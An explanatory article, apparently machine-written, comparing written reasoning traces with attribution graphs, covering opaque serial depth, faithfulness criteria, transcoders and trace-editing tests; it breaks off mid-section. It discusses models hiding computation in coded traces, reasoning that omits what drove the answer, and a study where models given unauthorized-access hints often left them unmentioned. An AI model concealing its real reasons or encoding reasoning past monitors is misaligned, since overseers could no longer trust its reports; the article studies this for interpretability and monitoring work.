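# Written reasoning and attribution graphs as explanations of what a language model computes

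## Two kinds of explanation and what each claims to describe

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. There are two quite different kinds of explanation for what led a model to a particular answer. The first is the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, which anyone with access to the text can read. The second is an attribution graph, which comes from inside the network. To make one, researchers replace some of the network's parts with an approximation that people can read more easily, then draw a graph of how those parts led to the output. Understanding either explanation requires some knowledge of how a model produces text.

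### How a model produces one token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector being updated at each position in the text is called that position's residual stream. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds to it. A layer typically has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention brings information from earlier positions to later ones, and the attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each earlier position contributes. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the next token. One run through all the layers is called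 a forward pass, and it produces one token. The model then adds that token to the text and runs again, until the answer is complete.

### Written reasoning as working memory and as a report

Chain-of-thought prompting became popular in 2022, when Jason Wei, Takeshi Kojima and their respective colleagues found that models solve harder problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. Developers have since trained models to do this at length without being prompted. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) gives two reasons for the practice: the steps can serve as an explanation for the reader, and they help the model compute the answer. Researchers cite the second reason more often.

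A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier positions to later ones. A late layer can affect an earlier one only through a written token, which the next pass reads as input. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through the written text, which the model uses as working memory.

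Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network's computation into elementary operations on at most two numbers. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of these operations between readable tokens in which each operation needs the result of the one before it. Running operations in parallel doesn't add to the depth. Summing a thousand numbers, for example, takes 999 additions but has a depth of only ten, because the numbers can be added in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and so on. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds ranging from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest, at the longest text each model accepts.

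Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow slightly different elementary operations, so their figures do not line up with those for Gemma, but they offer a handy approximation for a standard model:

$$\text{depth} \approx N\,(17 + \log_2 T + 4\log_2 w)$$

Here N is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the text and w the length of the residual-stream vector, with each logarithm rounded up to a whole number. For a hypothetical model with 100 layers, vectors of 16,384 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the total is 9,000 steps. Doubling the vector length adds 400 steps, while doubling the number of layers adds 9,000. A developer can therefore make a model much wider, so that it does far more parallel work in each pass, without much increasing the serial work it can do without writing out intermediate steps.

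The ceiling depends on the model's design. Some experimental models feed their internal vectors back into the first layer instead of a token, so each such step adds the depth of another pass. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. According to Fortune (2026), The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping, and OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its extent. OpenAI's chief scientist put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues still think it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it. A fixed number of loops raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it, as long as written tokens remain the only thing that passes from a late layer back to an early one.

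So the trace is part of the computation. It also reads like a report on the computation, and here the argument from layers gives much less support. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word before each loss. This person would write down the results worth keeping and leave out most of the work behind them, perhaps in a private shorthand. In their notation,

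$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where S<sub>k</sub> is the text so far, M is one forward pass and ⊕ means that the model appends the new token. Models do keep a cache of earlier results to save time, but in the standard design a fresh pass over the same tokens would rebuild everything in it.

Their other illustration is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that computes each number from those before it needs the earlier numbers to reach 42, but someone who sees only the list cannot tell how the program got from one number to the next. The program would work just as well if it added ten to each number when writing it and subtracted ten when reading it, but the list would then mislead anyone who took it at face value.

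The example with the added tens proves that such a code is possible, but it is not evidence that models use one. Korbak and colleagues expect that models mostly do not, because they first learn from human writing and so tend to use words as people do, but the paper warns that heavier training on results alone could weaken this tendency. Levy and colleagues' unqualified claim that the tokens are not a faithful explanation goes further than their evidence. The studies they cite found models that left out decisive influences or disregarded details of their own text, which shows that a reader cannot rely on a trace, but not how often traces are accurate. It is much harder to dispute that a trace omits work done inside each pass, because one token cannot record everything the pass did to produce it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, also reports that models often run several lines of computation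 in parallel while they write a single line of argument.

The layer argument also applies only to hard problems, because a model that could have found the answer in one pass doesn't have to use what it writes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted errors in the reasoning traces of three small models and found that the errors carried through to the answer more often on tasks that were harder for the models.

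### An account of one token

An attribution graph addresses a smaller question, which is what led the model to a particular token at a particular point in a text. In *Circuit Tracing*, which the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the words "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". Their graph has three main paths, which start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through units that promote the first letter of its word, then through units that promote "DAG", to the output.

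These units, called features, are each active on few inputs and often match a concept that a person can name. Researchers obtain them by training a transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce what the model's MLP layers do. In 2024, Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to trace circuits, which are chains of interacting features. Ameisen and colleagues took the core logic of their graphs from that work.

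A trace and a graph differ in how much computation they cover and in how much detail. A trace of a thousand tokens spans a thousand forward passes but preserves only the token each pass produced. A graph covers one pass on one prompt, and it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections even after Ameisen and colleagues remove its less influential parts. Describing all thousand passes in that detail would take a thousand graphs and an account of how they fit together.

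### What it means for an explanation to be faithful

In an invented example, a user asks a model which planet has the shortest day and mentions that a colleague thinks it is Saturn. Without that remark, the model correctly answers Jupiter. With it, the model writes that fast rotation flattens a planet, that Saturn is the most flattened planet in the solar system, and that Saturn must therefore have the shortest day. The argument never mentions the colleague. If someone changes Saturn to Jupiter in the second step and lets the model continue from there, it answers Jupiter. If someone deletes the colleague's remark but leaves the written argument unchanged, the model still answers Saturn.

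The argument is plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader. Its premises are true, but Saturn is flatter than Jupiter because it is less dense, so its flatness does not show that it has a shorter day. Causal dependence on the trace is the degree to which the answer changes when someone changes the trace, and here it is high. Trace faithfulness is the degree to which the trace accurately reports what produced the answer. This trace is only partly faithful. The answer did depend on the step about flattening, but the colleague's remark determined the choice between Jupiter and Saturn, and a reader could not learn that from the trace.

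Researchers would disagree about whether this trace is faithful. A common test adds a hint to the prompt and counts the trace as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer and the model does not mention it. The Saturn argument fails this test. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the test confuses incomplete accounts with unfaithful ones, and they found that traces that never mention a hint can still carry part of its effect to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the trace rather than bypassing it, so the Saturn argument would pass. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the visible reasoning must consistently reflect how the model computes the relevant information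 internally.

These disagreements also arise for other kinds of explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, studied explanations that score or pick out parts of a model's input, and showed that three established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the word "faithfulness" leaves open what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They did not study reasoning traces, but the Saturn case depends on the same choices. A reader who takes the trace to claim "these steps led to my answer" will find it largely accurate, while one who takes it to claim "these were my reasons, and there were no others" will not.

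Someone checking for a hidden influence needs to know whether the second claim is true, and high causal dependence does not establish it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) proposes editing the trace as a simple test of faithfulness. There is good reason to doubt the trace if the answer stays the same under every relevant edit. A change in the answer, as in the Saturn example, shows that the written steps matter but not what else influenced it. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from validity, since a trace can describe exactly what the model relied on and still contain bad reasoning.

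Mechanistic faithfulness is a property of the approximation behind an attribution graph. That approximation, the replacement model, can give the same output as the original by different means. Ameisen and colleagues therefore disturb both and compare how they respond; the closer the match, the higher the mechanistic faithfulness. The Saturn trace neither has this property nor lacks it, because nobody has yet built a replacement model for the case. (The term varies between papers: Jia and Mu use "mechanistic faithfulness" for the question of whether a trace reflects the model's internal computation.)

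Suppose researchers draw an attribution graph for the word "Saturn" in the final answer. They would probably trace the word to the written argument, since by then the colleague's remark no longer makes a difference. The graph could describe that pass correctly and still show no role for the remark, because the remark had its effect many passes earlier, when the model first turned its argument towards Saturn. To find that effect, the researchers would have to graph the token where the turn happened.

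### Explanations given after the answer

If the user now asks the model why it chose Saturn, its reply is a self-explanation, an account of its method given after the answer. The model writes this account in new forward passes, with the answer already in the text. Levy and colleagues stress that tokens affect only the computation that follows them. The reply therefore cannot have helped to produce the answer, and editing the reply could not change the answer. The reply may still be true, and it might even mention the colleague's remark, a cause that the model left out of its trace.

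A trace comes before the answer, so it can influence the answer, but it doesn't have to. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chains of thought that take part in the computation from rationalizations, which the model writes when it has in effect already settled on an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which the model keeps writing long after that point. Such a trace can read the same as one the model needed, so researchers have to intervene on the text or look inside the network to tell them apart.

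## How a replacement model and its attribution graph are built

The first step in looking inside the network is to choose which units to study. Ameisen and colleagues decided against neurons, the individual numbers that an MLP computes between its input and its output, because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), whose paper *circuit-tracer* describes an open software library for drawing attribution graphs, add that neurons are often non-zero, so it is hard to say when one is active.

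A transcoder eases both difficulties by having many more features than the MLP's input has numbers, often 32 times as many or more, and keeping nearly all of them at zero. Having so many features means each one can represent something narrower. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token.

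### The cross-layer transcoder

Their design is a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. It has a separate set of features for every layer of the model that contains an MLP. If x<sup>ℓ</sup> is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

The encoder matrix W<sub>enc</sub> has one row for each feature. A feature's preactivation is the dot product of its row with the residual stream, which is large when the residual stream points in the direction of that row. JumpReLU sets the preactivation to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

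The features then have to reproduce what the MLPs do. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

The estimate of layer 3's MLP output, for example, is the sum of what the features of layers 1, 2 and 3 write there. A feature reads the residual stream only at its own layer, but it has a different decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so it can contribute differently to the next MLP output than to one ten layers later.

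During training the original model stays as it is. Researchers run it on a large amount of text, record what goes into and comes out of its MLPs, and adjust the CLT's matrices to make the sum of two losses as small as possible:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \left\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell}\right\|^2 \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

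The reconstruction loss, on the left, is the squared difference between the CLT's estimates and the real MLP outputs y<sup>ℓ</sup>. The sparsity loss adds a penalty for every active feature i. The function tanh rises steadily for small values and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about λ no matter how strong it is, and the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The loss multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's decoder vectors. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

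A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues generally aimed for an average in the low hundreds of active features per token, because early trials with that many had produced graphs they could read. Neither loss measures whether a person can understand a feature. Researchers looked at the features and found that many match a nameable concept.

### Per-layer transcoders

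Many open tools use a simpler design, the per-layer transcoder. Its encoder works in the same way, but its features write only to the MLP output of their own layer:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = W_{dec}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}^{\ell}$$

Here b is a learned constant. Per-layer transcoders need much less memory than a CLT. To cover 17 layers, they need 17 decoder matrices, while a CLT needs 153, one for each pair of a layer it reads from and the same or a later layer it writes to. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers. Training took 17 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and the recorded activations would have filled about 20 terabytes without compression. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 processor-hours to train.

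Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced an open version of the method. For Google's Gemma 2, this version builds its graphs from per-layer transcoders that an earlier project, GemmaScope, had trained. The documentation for *circuit-tracer* now lists per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion. It lists CLTs only for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

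The two designs can produce quite different graphs of the same computation. In many models the vectors in the residual stream grow longer from layer to layer, so information fades unless later layers keep amplifying it. A per-layer transcoder represents each round of amplification with a new feature. When Ameisen and colleagues gave their model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced this path with features at layer 1 that write to all later layers. Over the full graph, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

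A shorter path is easier to follow and has fewer places where a missing feature could break it, but the chain that the CLT removes may be real. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then keep reinforcing each other through the layers. If the original model works that way, the CLT graph shows the wrong mechanism, even if it leads to the correct answer.

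### Making the copy match on one prompt

To build the replacement model, researchers replace the original model's MLPs with the transcoder's estimates of their outputs. Attention works as before, but computes its patterns from the altered residual stream. Because every estimate is slightly off, later layers receive inputs unlike those in the training data, and the errors can build up. The best replacement for the 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts.

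That is too loose a match for explaining a particular answer, so researchers build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. They run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values. At each layer and each token position, they then add an error term to the transcoder's estimate, equal to the difference between the estimate and the real MLP output. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning that they hold them at the recorded values. They do the same with the normalization denominators. (A model rescales each residual stream vector before processing it, and the denominator is the number it divides by.)

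The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original, with the same internal values at every layer. But it would do so with any transcoder, however poor. If every feature were zero, the error terms would equal the MLP outputs, and the match would still be perfect. The important question is therefore how much of the MLP outputs comes from the features rather than the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that agrees with a complicated function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

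### What an edge measures

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. It has a node for each token in the prompt, for each active feature at each position, for each error term, and for the likeliest next tokens. Hanna and colleagues include the likeliest tokens until these cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

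$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where a<sub>s</sub> is the activation of the source on this prompt and w<sub>s→t</sub> is the amount that one unit of that activation adds to the target. When the target is also a feature, the effective weight w is

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The first factor is what the source writes at layer ℓ, and the last is the direction that the target reads. The matrix J between them maps the source's output to the target's layer and position, summing over every route there. At each layer, a vector can stay at its position in the residual stream, or an attention head can copy it to a later position, multiplying it by the frozen attention weight and a fixed matrix specific to that head. J excludes routes through MLPs because other features and error terms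 already represent the MLPs' outputs. With per-layer transcoders, the sum over ℓ has a single term because the source writes at only one layer.

In the original model, nobody could divide up a feature's input this neatly. Doubling the source would also change the attention patterns and the denominators, so its effect on the target would not simply double, and it would depend on everything else in the prompt. With those quantities frozen, each route is multiplication by constants, and the contributions add up. Apart from any learned constant, the target's preactivation h<sub>t</sub> is the sum of its incoming edges:

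$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

The edge weights are therefore exact for that prompt. Hanna and colleagues explain that researchers previously had to either switch off features one at a time, which took a forward pass for each, or use gradients (rates of change), which gave a quicker but rougher estimate. In the frozen model, one backward pass from the target towards the input gives all the edges into that target. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) needed a minute or two for each graph of a model with 14 billion parameters, after limiting the graph to the 7,500 most influential features.

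The tradeoff for this exactness is that the graph includes the information that attention moved but doesn't explain why the model attended where it did. The edges also don't predict the effect of every change, because a change that pushes a feature below its JumpReLU threshold switches that feature off entirely.

### A toy graph

An invented graph with one token, two features, one error node and one output is small enough to check by hand. Feature f1 receives 2 from the token. Feature f2 receives 3 from f1 and 1 from the error node. The output receives 1 from f1 and 4 from f2.

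Feature f1 has no other input, so its activation is 2, and its edge of 3 to f2 has an effective weight of 1.5. Feature f2 gets 3 from f1 and 1 from elsewhere, so its activation is 4. The output's score is 5, with 1 from f1 and 4 from f2. If f1's activation is halved, it contributes 1.5 to f2 and 0.5 to the output, so f2 drops to 2.5 and the output's score drops to 3. But if f2 has a threshold of 3, it switches off, and the output's score drops to 0.5.

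A direct edge can understate how much a node matters, because the node may also act through other nodes. To include these indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target, so that each target's inputs add up to 1. In the toy graph, f1 gets all its input from the token. Feature f2 gets 0.75 from f1 and 0.25 from the error node, and the output gets 0.2 from f1 and 0.8 from f2.

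These shares go into a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The square of A contains the combined strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, its cube does the same for three-step paths, and so on. Adding them all up gives the influence matrix:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

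I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An attribution graph has no loops, so the series stops at the longest path, which in the toy graph has three steps. The row of B for the output works out as follows:

- f2 has only its direct edge, so its influence is **0.8**.
- f1 has a direct share of 0.2 and a path through f2 worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which makes **0.8**.
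- The token acts only through f1, so its influence is 1 × 0.8 = **0.8**.
- The error node acts only through f2, so its influence is 0.25 × 0.8 = **0.2**.

Feature f1 matters as much as f2, although its direct edge to the output is a quarter the size of f2's. When a graph has several outputs, Ameisen and colleagues average the outputs' rows, weighting each row by the probability of its output token.

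Influence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a node raises or lowers the activation of another. If the error node sent −1 to f2 instead of 1, it would lower f2's activation, but its influence would still be positive. Feature f2 would then send only 2 to the output, which is two thirds of the output's input, so the error node's influence would be 0.25 × 2/3, or about 0.17. Ameisen and colleagues also allow a version of the calculation that sets negative edges to zero, which would give the error node no influence.

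### Two scores for how much the features explain

Ameisen and colleagues use influence to calculate two scores, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) also applies to graphs of whole conversations. One, the replacement score, is the fraction of end-to-end paths, weighted by strength, that run from the prompt's tokens to the output through features alone. In the toy graph, paths starting at the token have a total strength of 0.8 and the rest, which start at the error node, have 0.2, so the score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. As Ameisen and colleagues note, the score equals the total influence of the token nodes in the unpruned graph.

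The completeness score is instead the fraction of each node's immediate inputs that comes from tokens or features, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The output node also needs a weight, which Ameisen and colleagues set to the output token's probability in their procedure for pruning edges. That probability is 1 here if the toy model has only one possible output.

| Edge | Raw weight | Share of target's input | Weight of target | Edge score |
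|---|---|---|---|---|
| token → f1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| f1 → f2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| error → f2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| f1 → output | 1 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| f2 → output | 4 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The edge scores add up to 2.6, of which the error node accounts for 0.2. Completeness is therefore 2.4 / 2.6, or about 0.92. (Without the output node it would be 1.4 / 1.6, or about 0.88.)

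Errors lower the replacement score more than the completeness score, because completeness counts an error only where it enters, while the replacement score compounds errors along each path. If every node in a simple chain takes a fifth of its input from an error node, completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is, but the replacement score is 0.64 for two steps and 0.41 for four. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real graphs for one prompt, where a CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, and per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

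Neither score follows directly from the reconstruction loss. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tested several sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct their own input. The one with the best completeness and replacement scores had a slightly higher reconstruction error than its closest rival (0.167 against 0.162). Draye and colleagues tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

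The same names can also refer to different measurements. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the versions from Neuronpedia, a website where people make and share these graphs. In those versions, a feature counts as explained only if someone has put it in a labelled group, so the scores depend on the grouping as well as on the transcoder. A replacement score of 0.8 does not mean that the replacement model picks the right token 80% of the time. Picking the right token would be a much harder test, because a single bad error anywhere could change the token.

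### Cutting the graph down

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then recalculate influence among the remaining nodes and keep the top edges that together account for 98% of it. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

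In the toy graph, a 98% threshold keeps every edge. An 80% threshold would keep the edges scored 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, leaving a chain from the token to f1 to f2 to the output. It would remove the other two edges, which are the error node's only connection and f1's direct connection to the output.

Ameisen and colleagues say that their pruning thresholds are arbitrary. They chose them by hand to get graphs that are small enough to read but still contain the important paths. They show the trade-off between size and completeness on the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". In the completeness scores for this example, pruned nodes count as errors.

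| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, this graph has 55 nodes, and almost a third of their weighted input comes from sources it no longer shows.

### Reading the acronym graph

One attribution graph can cover the model's whole completion of "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which is "DAG". The model's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, marks capitals with a special token, so "DAG" is represented by the single token "dag". The model therefore produces all three letters in one forward pass.

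Software does most of the work up to this point. Given the model, the transcoder, the prompt and the thresholds, it determines which features are active, how strongly they affect each other and which survive pruning. The result is a graph of numbered features. The diagram that Ameisen and colleagues publish has boxes with names such as "Digital", "say D_" and "say DAG". People grouped the features into these boxes and named them.

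To name a feature, a researcher looks at the texts that activate it most and at the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. Features near the network's input and output are the easiest to name. An early feature might respond only to the word "digital", and a late one might promote only tokens that start with D. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and researchers often look at their neighbours in the graph as well. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels generated by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable.

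Human labels can be wrong too. In a study of addition, the same researchers thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, because of the text that came after it activated in the examples. It responded instead to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They found the mistake by plotting the feature's response to every pair of numbers below 100, which was possible because there are only 10,000 pairs. No complete list of inputs exists for a feature that seems to be about acronyms or harmful requests.

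Each box is a group of features, which Ameisen and colleagues call a supernode. Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different contexts or with different capitalization. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features, so they go into one box. The "say D_" box contains six features, and the "say _A" box contains only one. The arrow between two boxes is a weighted average of the edges between their features.

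Some grouping is unavoidable because features are often narrower than the concepts people want to discuss. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, completes with the word "during". No feature was active on all twelve, so there was no single feature for saying "during". They also tried to group features automatically, by the similarity of their decoder vectors or of their connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Even in their own groups, some features fit poorly. In a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan, the group labeled with his name contains a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

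Researchers can limit this freedom by writing the grouping rule down in advance. Hanna and Ameisen studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". They counted a feature as representing the planned word if it was active at the last position and either promoted that word or had the word in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. This rule selected mostly the same features they had found by hand. The rule is still a choice, but other researchers can apply it and get the same groups.

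Besides the three parallel paths, the acronym graph has a box called "say DA_", which receives input from both "Digital" and "Analytics" and promotes "DAG". Each word's features also have a direct edge to the output. Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym, and that the acronym has already started with N. In the original model, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of every feature in one box at a time. Reversing a word's box weakened the box for its first letter, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Reversing "say _A" hardly affected the output until they multiplied its activation by −5 instead of −1. They put this down to the box having only one feature and acting mostly through "say DA_".

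These results support the arrows more than the labels on the boxes, because a mislabeled box containing the same features would give the same numbers. The researchers also chose, for each box, to intervene in the range of layers that reduced the score for "DAG" the most.

The word "National" is almost missing from the graph, although the N in the prompt comes from it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which a graph with frozen attention cannot show. The researchers deliberately left other features out of the published diagrams because they considered them necessary but uninteresting, such as features that only indicate that a problem is arithmetic. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output the boxes in a diagram account for. The completeness and replacement scores they report describe the larger graphs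 behind the diagrams.

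## Tests that edit the prompt or the written reasoning

To test a reasoning trace, a researcher only needs to be able to send text to a model. They can change the trace, or the prompt that led to it, and see what happens to the answer.

### Editing the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tried four edits that later studies still borrow from. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, collected 100 reasoning traces for each question, edited the traces and asked for the answer again. Each edit checks for a different way a trace could fail as an explanation.

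**Truncation** cuts the trace off after each sentence in turn. If the model gives the same answer with none of the trace as with all of it, the reasoning was probably post hoc, meaning the model settled on the answer before writing anything. If the answer keeps changing until the last sentences, the model needed those steps.

**Inserted mistakes** are a more direct test of whether the model uses its written reasoning. A second model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error, and the original model continues from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those people own at least four, and the model has to find the percentage of the whole population that owns at least four. In its original trace, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options,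 and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so it was clearly using the trace.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the trace or may have detected the error and worked around it. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts altered reasoning into the traces of large reasoning models, uses the term "silent corrections" for errors the model fixes without stating that it has done so. These corrections are more likely on tasks where the model must fix any error before it can reach a conclusion.

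**Paraphrasing** tests whether the written reasoning contains a hidden code. A second model rewords the reasoning without seeing the question, which would destroy any information stored in punctuation or word choice. Accuracy hardly changed, so the model probably wasn't relying on such a code. But a code in the content itself, such as adding ten to each Catalan number, would survive rewording.

**Filler** replaces the trace with a row of dots. This tests whether reasoning helps only because more tokens give the model more forward passes, which it might use for computation unrelated to the words. If so, dots should help as much as reasoning does. They didn't help at all, and on some tasks accuracy fell slightly, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training. This is evidence against such hidden computation in this model, but a model trained on filler might learn to use the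 extra passes.

Lanham and colleagues summarized the truncation and mistake tests with a score that is 0 if the edit never changes the answer and rises as the answer depends more on the later steps. Five of the eight tasks show the range:

| Task | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
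| LogiQA (logic problems) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The written reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and ARC Easy. A model can also depend on its written reasoning without becoming much more accurate, as on LogiQA, where accuracy rose by only one point.

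The scores depend on the model as well as the task. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the models relied less on the trace as they got larger and as the sums got easier. The traces in these experiments averaged four sentences, while recent reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

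Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to find out how the model really reasoned. A trace could pass all four tests and still be unfaithful. A post hoc trace could also be faithful, since a model that had already settled on an answer might still give its real reasons.

### Planting a hint in the prompt

Editing the trace cannot reveal an influence that the trace leaves out. To detect such an omission, researchers need to know about an influence in advance, and the easiest way is to plant one. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts to push a model towards a particular answer, then checked whether its reasoning mentioned them. Chua and Evans (2025) adopted this method in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* because a model's full internal reasoning may be too complex to determine. With a planted cue, researchers need to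 know only one influence on the answer.

The best-known version is a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options, or invented metadata that contained the answer. Others were more troubling. In one, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave it the answer, and let it decide whether to use it. When a hint changed a model's answer, another language model checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

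Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. Traces that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

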